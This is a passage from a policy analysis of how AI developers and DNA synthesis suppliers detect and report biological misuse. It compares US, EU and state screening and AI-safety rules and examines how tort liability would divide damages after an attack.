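The report describes banned accounts and shared intelligence, but mentions no police referrals or arrests in the biological cases. Anthropic writes that it would report users to the authorities if their malicious intent were clear, but that sophisticated users rarely make it clear. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might notify law enforcement in egregious cases of biological misuse. Neither company seems to publish how many people it has reported for this reason, so outsiders can't tell whether either has reported anyone.

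Judging what counts as egregious is difficult even when the subject is less technical. After a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the suspect's account in June 2025. The company had considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral. A lower threshold might have helped in this case, but it would also have led OpenAI to report many people who were writing fiction or venting.

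### One warning, step by step

The invented customer who planned a project with a chatbot and then ordered DNA is a useful test of how warnings get passed on. This time, both the chatbot company and the DNA supplier are careful.

1. In March the developer's filter flags a conversation. A reviewer thinks the questions could come from a student but dislikes the tone of a few, and closes the account. The developer has an email address, a payment card and the text of the conversation.
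2. No American law generally obliges the developer to tell anyone. The reviewer sees no immediate threat to life, so the matter ends there.
3. In May the customer orders DNA. The supplier's software flags a sequence of concern, the supplier asks which institution the work is for, and the answer doesn't check out. The supplier refuses the order.
4. The customer has no federal funding, so the 2026 policy doesn't oblige the supplier to report the refusal. It reports it to the FBI anyway.
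5. An FBI agent looks up the name, finds nothing and pays a visit. The customer describes a vaccine project and apologises for the muddle about the institution. The agent has no reason to ask an AI company about an account that nobody has mentioned.

Each warning is weak evidence alone, but together they describe somebody who asked a chatbot worrying questions and, two months later, gave a false affiliation to buy dangerous DNA. An agent who knew both things would probably not have accepted the apology.

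The supplier's side would have worked better if the customer had been federally funded. NTI describes a duty on suppliers to report concerns they can't resolve, in addition to the screening services' direct reports to federal authorities. NIST will set standard timelines and procedures. Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years, so investigators could look back at an order that seemed harmless when it arrived. None of this applies in full until October 2027.

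| Who notices something | Must they report it? | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| American AI developer | Generally no, but it may | Usually the FBI |
| DNA supplier, federally funded customer | Yes, if it can't resolve a concern | Federal authorities such as the FBI |
| Verified screening service, federally funded customer | Yes, if it flags the order | Federal authorities such as the FBI |
| DNA supplier, other customer | No, but it may | Usually the FBI |
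| Anyone in Britain who knows or believes that they could help prevent terrorism | Yes | Police |

The forum post *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* notes that the 2024 framework already had suppliers attest that they reported suspicious orders to the FBI. Only warnings from suppliers have ever had a regular route to the government.

### What blocks a match

The simplest obstacle is that the developer's and supplier's records may have nothing in common. The developer has an email address, while the supplier has a name and a delivery address. If the customer reached the model through a reseller, the developer's record is of the reseller. Some business customers also pay for a service under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations. The platform in the chikungunya case used such a service, and Anthropic concluded that serving advanced biological capabilities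 safely requires keeping at least some data. Keeping that data would reduce the privacy of many honest companies that chose these services to protect their research.

Privacy law is a further barrier. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when companies that carry or store people's messages can disclose the contents to outsiders, with an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Courts have not settled how far the act covers conversations with an AI model. A developer could probably send an explicit threat to the FBI, but it would have much weaker legal grounds for sending a student's odd questions to a DNA supplier. European data-protection law requires a legal basis for each disclosure, which a company may have for a serious suspicion but is unlikely to have for a vague one.

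Companies also worry about competition law. If DNA suppliers shared a list of customers they had refused, a customer on it might call this an agreement among rivals to boycott a buyer. A list kept by an independent body and limited to security concerns would be easier to defend, but a cautious lawyer will still advise a supplier not to start one. A scientist whom a company wrongly named might also sue, and could lose a job or a grant long before winning. A company that writes down its suspicions also creates evidence that it knew of a possible threat.

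Secrecy can both hinder and help efforts to prevent misuse. If the FBI is already watching a suspect, it may want the chatbot account left open, but it can't say so to a company whose staff have no clearance. The company then closes the account, which alerts the suspect. However, Monrad and colleagues list "strategic ambiguity" among their goals for 2030, meaning that an attacker shouldn't easily be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. A bulletin warning the whole industry about a weak supplier would help attackers as much as it helped the supplier's rivals.

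False alarms are probably the largest obstacle, and matching developers' flags with suppliers' flags could greatly reduce them. Suppose a million people use both chatbots and DNA suppliers for biology, and in one year developers flag 1% of them and suppliers flag 1%. If the two sets of flags are unrelated, 19,900 people have at least one flag and only 100 have both. At ten hours per inquiry, investigating everyone with a flag would take 199,000 hours, a year's work for about 120 full-time investigators, while investigating the 100 would take 1,000 hours.

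The flags would be related, because the honest people who discuss dangerous viruses with chatbots are often the ones who order DNA. If developers have also flagged 30% of the people whom suppliers flag, investigators would have 3,000 names to check instead of 100, most of them virologists. They would have to set aside those with known employers and approved projects, and so could miss insiders. If an attacker has an even chance of setting off each alarm independently, investigating only people with both flags would miss three attackers in four. Investigators should therefore use matches to decide which cases come first, but still respond to serious single warnings.

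### Ways of passing on a warning

Under the 2026 policy, screening services report directly, which helps because they have less to lose than a supplier, who loses a sale and perhaps a customer by reporting someone. But direct reporting could produce too many reports. The invented large supplier had 10,000 flagged orders a year, nearly all from honest customers. If the screening service reported every flag before review, the FBI would get 10,000 reports a year from that one supplier, compared with about 100 if only unresolved orders were reported and 1% stayed unresolved after review. NIST's procedures will largely determine whether reports are sent before or after review.

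A clearing house would collect warnings from many companies in one place. American law already uses one for child sexual abuse material, which online companies must report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The centre passes the reports to the right police force, so companies don't have to work out which one to contact. An abusive image is usually illegal in itself, and software can often recognise a known one, but a question about a virus is legal and hard to judge, so a biological clearing house would need scientists to read the reports.

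Several proposals would move DNA suppliers in this direction. CSIS notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a way for suppliers to share data. The Belfer Center recommends a central system that could recognise an order split among several suppliers, and mandatory reporting when a customer fails a legitimacy check. Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes two bills from September 2026. One would require the Department of Homeland Security to draw up a plan within 45 days that identifies, among other things, the organisations through which biotechnology companies share information about threats. The bills mainly aim to protect these companies from intruders, but the same organisations could carry warnings about customers. None of these proposals would bring in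 the part of the warning that would come from AI developers.

Two organisations can match their lists without handing over everyone's records, by using cryptographic methods that reveal only which entries appear on both. These methods would work here only if both lists used the same kind of identifier, such as a phone number, and somebody would still have to hear appeals from people who were on both lists for innocent reasons.

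Industry bodies can share warnings without waiting for a law. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, announced an agreement in 2025 under which its members share information about threats and weaknesses. This helps when a user refused by one company turns to another, as happened on the platform in the chikungunya case. But the model that complies may belong to a company outside the forum, and a group that publishes open-weight models has no user accounts to close. DNA suppliers have their own consortium, so a warning shared within the forum wouldn't reach them.

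Banks have reported suspicious customers to the US Treasury for decades. The law protects a bank from being sued over a report and forbids it to tell the customer. Investigators can also ask banks, through the Treasury, whether they hold an account for a named suspect, and banks that register may share suspicions with each other. DNA suppliers and AI developers could use all of these arrangements. But a bank can face a heavy penalty for failing to report and none for reporting too much, and American financial firms now file more than four million reports a year, too many for anyone to read closely. Under similar pressure, AI developers might also report too much, for example by reporting every student who asks about anthrax.

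Reporting is much easier under the rules on explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that can also go into a bomb. European Union rules require sellers, including online marketplaces, to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, and Britain has a similar duty. Staff need no training in chemistry to notice a customer who can't explain what the product is for. In 2004 employees of a London storage depot told the police about a large quantity of fertiliser that a customer was keeping there. The police replaced it with something harmless and later arrested the group. The security service was already watching some of its members, so the storage company's report and the secret intelligence each made the other more useful.

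In Norway, by contrast, the security police did not follow up a warning in time. Customs officers sent them a list in 2010 of people who had bought chemicals from a Polish supplier, and it included the man who killed 77 people the following July. A reporting duty on sellers only moves the problem to an office that may be short of staff. The FBI will need scientists and agents to respond to reports from DNA suppliers as much as the suppliers need software to produce them.

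The banks' system of inquiries is probably the most useful one to borrow for the invented customer. When a supplier reported a concern that it couldn't resolve, the FBI would send the customer's details to the main AI developers. Each would answer only whether it had closed a matching account for biological misuse, and investigators would need a court's permission to read the conversations. With 100 unresolved orders a year and five developers, there would be 500 lookups a year, and nobody would open the records of people who had never failed a check. The system would need a law to protect the developers that answered. It would also miss anyone who had used an open-weight model or somebody else's account, and for those people the FBI would have only the supplier's report and the agent's visit.

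## The rules that bind suppliers and AI developers

Congress will need to pass a law if the FBI is to ask AI developers about a customer whom a DNA supplier has reported, because the current rules treat suppliers and developers separately. Four questions make the two sets of rules easier to compare: whom does each rule bind, what does it require, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach?

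### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended mandatory screening standards and suggested limiting federal research money to buyers who used compliant suppliers. Epstein and colleagues recount that a group of government agencies, convened the following year, preferred voluntary guidelines. Officials could update guidelines more easily than a law as the science changed, and guidelines would not need a regulator.

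The US health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (HHS, 2010) was voluntary, and nobody checked whether suppliers followed it. The department did not finish a broader version until 2023, and that was voluntary too. In April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reported that many American suppliers screened their orders, but that some American firms and many foreign ones skipped screening to save money.

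The White House took up the advisory board's idea of attaching conditions to research funding in April 2024, about 17 years after the board suggested it. Researchers with federal life-sciences money could buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from firms that followed the new framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says the condition also applied to US-funded work abroad.

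The weak point of the 2024 framework was verification. Suppliers declared their own compliance and could screen with commercial, open-source or in-house software, with NIST's standards applying where they existed. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two stages of screening. From April 2025, suppliers were to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA, against official lists of dangerous agents. From October 2026, they were to check stretches of 50 and also screen for any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, from any organism.

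In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took 18 months, and the framework's stricter stage was due to begin before they finished. Eleven days before that date, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out that suppliers would soon have to recognise sequences by what they do instead of by their resemblance to a listed one, and that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared. Without it, a supplier could hardly have known whether it was complying.

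### The 2026 screening policy

Like the framework, the new policy binds buyers. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research, directly or through another recipient, may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". Suppliers don't have to seek certification, but those without it will lose these customers.

According to NTI, a supplier that wants to qualify must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool that NIST has verified, check who its customers are, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers what benchtop machines may make. It will take full effect in October 2027, after a phase-in that 王 puts at 340 days.

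The largest change from 2024 is that NIST, rather than the supplier, will verify the screening tools and will test both tools and suppliers by imitating an attacker. 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But its value depends on how well NIST does the verification, and NIST's funding is uncertain.

The penalties fall mainly on the buyer, who can lose federal funding. The policy also makes compliance relevant to federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A university that knowingly buys from an uncertified supplier while claiming grant money could therefore be making a false claim. The act allows triple damages and lets an insider with evidence sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A laboratory's own staff may therefore be more likely than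 NIST to expose a breach.

NTI mentions no fine for a supplier whose screening fails. The supplier would presumably lose its certification, which would be a severe loss for a firm that sells mostly to universities but trivial for others. A buyer who used a certified supplier in good faith would have done nothing wrong, so if the supplier shipped a dangerous order by mistake, possibly nobody would pay a penalty under the policy.

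Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but told Science that some key terms are vague, and he considers the 50-nucleotide minimum a weakness. A lower minimum would produce more false alarms, because harmless organisms share many short stretches of DNA with dangerous relatives. Epstein and colleagues report that in 2006 this was a reason for not screening short pieces at all. But Monrad and colleagues write that technical advances in the past six months mean that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and that Sentinel Bio is now working on ways to screen shorter fragments.

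Sentinel Bio had to adjust a strategy it published only in June, whereas the policy requires a review at least every four years. Between reviews, NIST can update its list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, so the technical part of the policy could keep up if NIST has the staff. A change to the minimum length might have to wait until officials revise the policy. A future president could also withdraw the policy.

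The policy does not cover private buyers. The May 2025 executive order aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, but the policy only says that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI finds no mechanism in the policy for encouraging this. The likely reason is that a president can attach conditions to federal grants but generally needs Congress to regulate private sales.

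*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That figure is a poor measure of the gap, because the researchers who do the other 75% have grants and employers to lose, while somebody planning an attack can buy privately. The danger depends on whether private customers can find a supplier that doesn't screen. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen everyone once they have to screen some, which seems likely for firms with many university customers, because running two procedures is a nuisance.

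### Two bills in Congress

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, would close most of this gap. Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in January 2026 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also create a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and order a review of the government's current powers over biotechnology.

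*Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill, says the bill would cover every supplier selling to American customers, with audits and tests that imitate attackers. The duty would then move from the buyer to the seller, and a private customer's order would get the same check as a university's.

The bill would also change the penalties. Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens* opposes it as a federal takeover of the material needed to study pandemics, and quotes maximum penalties of $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. Whether these are large enough depends on the firm. The small supplier in the earlier example saves $80,000 a year by not screening, so a $750,000 fine outweighs the saving if the yearly chance of paying it is above about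 11%. The large supplier saves $2.6 million, so even a certain maximum fine would cost it less than a year's screening. This comparison would change completely if the government could fine a firm for each unscreened order.

Fleetwood's concern about government control of the list deserves a better answer than the bill's supporters usually give. Under S. 3741, the Secretary would decide which sequences are of concern after consulting other agencies, industry and researchers. Carelessly expanding the list could delay a lot of vaccine work. But somebody has to write a list, and suppliers now make these decisions privately, without consultation or appeal.

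The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. It appears to be the bill from August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, that ChinaTalk describes as narrower than the Senate's. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them. The combined law would bind every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer that sells to American or foreign customers. Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test screening tools against AI-designed sequences too.

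Neither bill had become law by 12 November 2026. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the two-year Congress ends, in this case at the start of January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to introduce them again. NTI is therefore aiming for enactment early in the next Congress. Lapsing is common and doesn't show that support has faded, but Mehta and Hopkins warn that partisan and jurisdictional disputes can stop even bipartisan measures.

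States have begun to act without Congress. California passed a statute in 2022 on gene synthesis suppliers and its public universities, and legislators there and in New York have since introduced bills that would require screening more widely. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, gives California credit for acting but fears a patchwork of state rules that would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. A state mandate can still be useful if suppliers follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, as companies sometimes do, but it wouldn't affect a supplier that could do without customers in that state.

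### Ordering from a laxer country

A customer who wants to avoid one country's rules can order from a supplier in another. The supplier makes the DNA under its own country's law and mails it in a small tube that looks like any other laboratory supply. The American policy doesn't apply to the purchase if the customer has no grant to lose. Export controls can stop some shipments, but Mehta and Hopkins point out that they have historically relied on lists of regulated items, so they do little about an unlisted sequence.

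S. 3741 would apply to foreign suppliers that sell to Americans, although Commerce would find it hard to collect a fine from a firm with no American office or bank account. It would not apply to foreign suppliers selling to foreign customers, but those sales also matter to Americans because a contagious pathogen released in one country can spread to others.

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Some suppliers may screen without advertising it, so the true share could be higher. The paper's supplier total is much larger than IFP's count of about 200, probably because IFP counted only suppliers of gene-length DNA. The paper adds that governments in many poorer countries have not considered the issue, rather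 than opposing it. Free software and technical help might therefore achieve more there than diplomatic pressure.

Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. It resembles the American guidance of 2023, but Mehta and Hopkins note that it has no enforcement comparable to the American condition on funding.

The European Commission proposed a binding rule in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. It would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027, though a law's duties usually begin some time after it is adopted.

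The European bill bases its fine on revenue, while S. 3741 sets a flat maximum. The small supplier in the example has sales of $2 million, so a 5% fine would be $100,000, only slightly more than the $80,000 it saves each year by not screening. The large supplier has sales of $200 million and could owe $10 million, nearly four times what it saves. The flat maximum would therefore deter small firms more strongly than the revenue-based fine would, but large firms less strongly. An attacker could find a careless supplier of any size, so the best rule would allow fines up to whichever amount is higher.

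New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would require screening and leave the details to a regulator, but it has stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, not its screening requirement. A measure inside a larger bill can fail for unrelated reasons, which is an argument for separate legislation. However, a small technical measure may never get a legislature's attention on its own.

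Mehta and Hopkins's table of foreign screening policies, which runs to December 2025, has no entry for Australia. Australia regulates laboratories that handle listed pathogens and toxins under a scheme for security-sensitive biological agents. That scheme puts the duty on people who already hold a dangerous agent, whereas screening is meant to stop people from making one.

### Access to the American market

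The argument that American rules may spread without a treaty depends on the size of the American market. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA and think domestic rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

Mehta and Hopkins give drug testing as a precedent. Strict standards from the American drug regulator created early demand for independent testing companies, which then sold their services abroad. Nearly all independent DNA screening companies are already American, and Mehta and Hopkins want tax incentives, export finance and a NIST certificate to help them sell abroad too. The prospect of exports gives Congress a commercial reason to support screening, but it could also make foreign governments suspicious of a standard that benefits American firms. Aligning the rules with those of ISO, the international standards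 body, as Mehta and Hopkins also recommend, would help reduce that suspicion.

The argument works well for large exporters but badly for small local suppliers. Suppose certification costs a foreign firm $80,000 a year and the firm makes a 20% profit on each sale before that expense. To break even on certification, it needs $400,000 of sales a year to customers who insist on it. A firm that sells $5 million to such customers earns $1 million from them and will certainly get certified. A firm that sells them $50,000 earns $10,000 and will drop them. The uncertified suppliers will then be those with few American customers, and an attacker can order from them too.

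The 2026 policy also gives foreign firms little reason to treat all their customers alike. NTI observes that suppliers who serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but that nothing requires it. A firm could carefully screen its American university orders and ship the rest unchecked. Access to the American market would encourage wider screening if certification required firms to screen every order worldwide. This would demand much more of foreign firms, and some would leave the American market, but certification would then show that a firm screens all its orders.

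### Prospects for cooperation with China

China is the hardest test of the argument about market access, because it has many suppliers and no national screening guidance. Some of its large firms, such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech, do belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and attest that they screen.

ChinaTalk recommends that the two governments discuss screening in their talks on AI. An epidemic would endanger both countries, and neither government would have to give up anything central to its interests. Compliance would also be fairly easy to verify. For example, the governments could agree to let an independent body place harmless test orders with suppliers in both countries, which would reveal nothing about either side's AI models or military research.

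Cooperation would be harder once an order had been flagged. Mehta and Hopkins write that distrust discourages the two countries from sharing information about suspicious customers, which investigators need to connect attempts made in different places. An illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, which they say Chinese nationals ran, led to calls for tighter measures, particularly on Chinese suppliers.

American trade policy also weakens the market-access argument. The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) describes several restrictions on Chinese biotechnology. The White House budget office must publish its first list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026. In October the Treasury proposed to prohibit certain American investments in the Chinese industry. WuXi AppTec, a large contract research company, came off the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies only after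 a court order, and the Pentagon may list it again.

These measures may be justified on other grounds, but a Chinese supplier that expects to lose its American customers anyway has no commercial reason to adopt American screening. The United States could keep the incentive by letting firms with good screening records sell ordinary DNA to American customers, regardless of who owns the firms. Congress seems unlikely to allow this for Chinese firms. An agreement in which China writes its own rule, starting from the consortium's protocol, looks more promising than one that relies on China adopting an American certificate.

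### What AI developers must do

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what they do to reduce the risk, and how they review those measures before release.

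SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way this can happen, under the definition, is that a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes risks from information that was publicly available in substantially similar form from another source, which is close to the idea of uplift.

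California's law lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and doesn't specify which requests to refuse. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its published framework. A developer that promises less therefore has fewer commitments it can be penalized for breaking. Publication limits this advantage somewhat, because journalists and rivals can compare frameworks, and a company that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days.

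The law does not provide for routine inspections, and no state official tests a model before release. Companies must describe how they use outside assessors, and they may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Misuse generally counts as an incident only once it has caused harm, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report the scientists whose chikungunya proposal it blocked.

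New York's RAISE Act will apply similar duties from January 2027. It shortens the normal deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also taken up the subject with SB 315, so AI developers may face a patchwork of state rules like the one Gammack fears for DNA.

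The European Union's AI Act goes further than the California or New York laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, including by imitating attackers, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. The act's preamble mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including ways a model could make weapons easier to develop. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 requires every signatory to assess these risks.

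The act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that publishes such a model's parameters must still assess what people could do with them, which rightly places the duty at the time of release. But both size thresholds leave out almost every specialised biological tool, so a university group that releases one has no duties under these provisions, however much uplift the tool gives.

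The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

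### Which duty is stricter, and which is better checked

The table sets out the main rules, including the American and European proposals that are not yet law.

| Rule | Whom it binds | To do what | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Nobody | Screen orders and customers | Nobody | Nothing |
| US framework, 2024 (replaced) | Federally funded buyers | Buy from suppliers that say they screen | Mostly the suppliers themselves | Funding at risk |
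| 2026 screening policy, in full force October 2027 | Federally funded buyers | Buy from certified suppliers that use verified tools | NIST | Loss of funding, exclusion for up to five years, fraud claims |
| S. 3741 (bill) | Suppliers selling to US customers | Screen all orders and customers | Commerce, with audits and simulated attacks | Up to $500,000 for individuals, $750,000 for organisations |
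| EU Biotech Act (proposal) | Firms making or selling DNA or RNA in the EU | Screen orders and customers | Member states, through audits | Up to 5% of global revenue |
| California SB 53 | Largest AI developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Attorney general, with help from whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largest AI developers | Much the same, with faster incident reports | New state office, attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
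| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general models | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks | EU AI Office | Up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million |

When a federally funded laboratory places an order, the supplier will have a stricter duty than an American AI developer has, and its compliance will be checked more closely. The supplier has to screen a specified length of DNA with a tool that somebody else has approved, and NIST will look for failures in its screening. The developer mostly has to keep its own commitments. The supplier also has to report its suspicions, whereas a developer's legal duty to report misuse usually starts after somebody has been hurt.

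For an order from a private American customer, the result is reversed. The supplier has no duty under federal policy, while a large developer has to follow its framework whoever is using the model. An attacker can therefore avoid the strictest duty in the system by not having a federal grant. For now, Europe is also stricter with AI developers than with suppliers, because the AI Act already applies and the Biotech Act is still a proposal.

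Checks on suppliers and AI developers differ partly because suppliers' work is easier to test. A tester can order a harmless sequence that should raise an alarm and see whether the firm notices. There is no comparable test with a known right answer for a long conversation about virology, where a good filter has to infer intention from indirect signs. Legislators could therefore reasonably give suppliers more exact rules than developers. But this doesn't justify the lack of any routine outside check in California, since Europe has given its AI Office the power to run one.

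### Whether the rules take account of downstream controls

None of these AI laws makes a developer's duty depend on how well DNA suppliers screen. SB 53 compares what an attacker could learn from a model with what they could learn from other sources, but the comparison leaves out anything that would stop the attacker afterwards. A company could consider screening when deciding whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", because good screening makes an attack less likely, but it doesn't have to. It could also assume that suppliers screen well without checking.

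The European code of practice comes closest to linking a developer's safeguards to how well suppliers screen DNA orders. Among the things that affect a model's risk, it lists the balance between attack and defence and the number and abilities of people who might misuse the model. A signatory could treat DNA screening as part of the defence, but the code doesn't explain how to do so or how much stricter a developer should be where screening is poor.

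Rules for suppliers don't depend on AI safeguards either. A supplier has the same duty whether a customer's chatbot had strict filters or none, which is sensible because the supplier usually can't know which model the customer used. In New York, Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act and a DNA screening bill in the State Assembly as separate measures.

A small amendment would make the dependence visible by requiring a developer's published framework to state what it assumes about downstream controls, what evidence supports the assumption, and what the developer will change if the evidence gets worse. California's attorney general can already act when a company breaks its own framework, so a developer that relied on suppliers' screening and then ignored a run of failed test orders could be penalized. Compliance would cost very little, but the amendment would only work if NIST or somebody else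 published suppliers' results in a form that developers could use without showing attackers which firm had failed.

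## Liability and insurance after an attack

Fines and lost grants punish a firm for breaking a rule, even if nobody gets hurt. After an attack, the victims could also sue the firms whose products the attacker used. A firm that expects such suits has a reason to pay for prevention, and the strength of that reason depends on how courts would divide the damages among the firms.

### What victims would have to prove

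Tort law determines when someone who causes an injury must compensate the victim. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts use negligence for most accidents and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, according to *Liability for Accidents* (2005) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School.

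Shavell shows that both negligence and strict liability can lead a firm to take the right precautions, but only strict liability makes it consider how much of the risky activity to do. Under negligence, a developer with reasonable filters owes nothing for attacks that get past them, so it has no financial reason to ask whether offering its model to ten times as many people is worth the extra risk.

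Under both rules, victims must show that the firm caused their losses, and the firm will argue that the attacker did. Lawyers call a later act that breaks the chain of causation a superseding cause, and a deliberate crime is the classic example. The main exception is a foreseeable crime, especially one the firm should have been guarding against.

Past lawsuits over terrorist attacks have had mixed results. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued a manufacturer of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court ruled in 1998 that the manufacturer was not liable because the bombers' crime had broken the chain of causation. In the litigation over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, a jury put 68% of the fault on the Port Authority, which owned the building, and 32% on the terrorists. New York's highest court overturned the result in 2011, but only because the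 Port Authority had been acting as a government body.

A DNA supplier would find it harder than a fertiliser company to argue that an attack was unforeseeable, because screening exists to prevent such attacks. AI developers have a similar problem, since several publish safety frameworks that name biological weapons as a risk.

### Sharing a bill of 100

Suppose an attack causes 100 units of damage and the attacker has no money. A court finds the AI developer 30% at fault and the DNA supplier 70%, but the supplier has only 10 units. Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victims can claim the full 100 units from either firm, and a firm that pays more than its share can try to recover the excess from the other.

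| Rule | Developer pays | Supplier pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Several liability, with half the fault assigned to the attacker | 15 | 10 | 75 |
| Joint and several liability | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| The attacker's crime breaks the chain | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under joint and several liability, the developer can claim 60 units back from the supplier, but the supplier has no money left to pay. American states differ on which rule applies and on whether a jury may assign part of the fault to a criminal, so how much victims recover could depend heavily on where they sue.

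The liability rule also affects what firms spend on prevention. Suppose the chance of this attack is 1% a year, and better screening at the supplier would halve it at a cost of 0.3 units a year. The screening is worth buying because it prevents an expected loss of 0.5 units a year. But the supplier won't buy it, because it expects to lose only 0.1 units a year under either rule. If the shares of fault stay the same, the screening saves the developer 0.15 units a year under several liability and 0.45 under joint and several liability, so the developer would gain by paying for it only under the second rule.

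That result is attractive because it would lead a rich company to pay for a cheap control that a poor one can't afford. But the developer doesn't know which supplier an attacker will choose, and it has no contract that lets it inspect any of them. In Shavell's main examples of making one party pay for another's failures, the paying party has some control over the other. Employers, for example, can train their staff.

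Joint liability may also seem unfair because a company with 30% of the fault could pay 90% of the bill, but without it, people with no fault would bear 60%. Some states compromise by applying joint liability only to defendants with more than half the fault. In this case, that rule would apply only to the supplier, which can't pay, so people with no fault would still bear the 60%.

### Firms that cannot pay, or that nobody sues

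In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell names four things that determine whether lawsuits or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each approach costs to administer.

His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the second and third into a formula. A firm spends x on care, which lowers p(x), the chance of causing harm h. Society wants it to minimise x + p(x)h. But the firm has assets y, and victims sue successfully with probability q, so it actually minimises

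x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. Suppose a pandemic causes $10 trillion in harm, and there is an even chance that victims can trace it well enough to win. A DNA supplier worth $1 million would take care as if the harm were $500,000. A developer that could pay $500 billion would act as if it were $250 billion. That is a strong incentive, but it is only 2.5% of the real harm, and the developer's market value might collapse after the attack.

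The chance of a successful suit could be well below one half. Suppose investigators can prove only that the DNA came from one of ten suppliers of equal size. Courts have traditionally required a probability above 50% that a defendant caused the harm, so none of the ten would be liable. Some courts have instead divided damages by market share, which would make each supplier pay a tenth. Shavell shows that dividing damages by each firm's likelihood of having caused the harm can restore the right incentives, but market share is a poor guide to that likelihood if some firms are safer than others. A careful supplier would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

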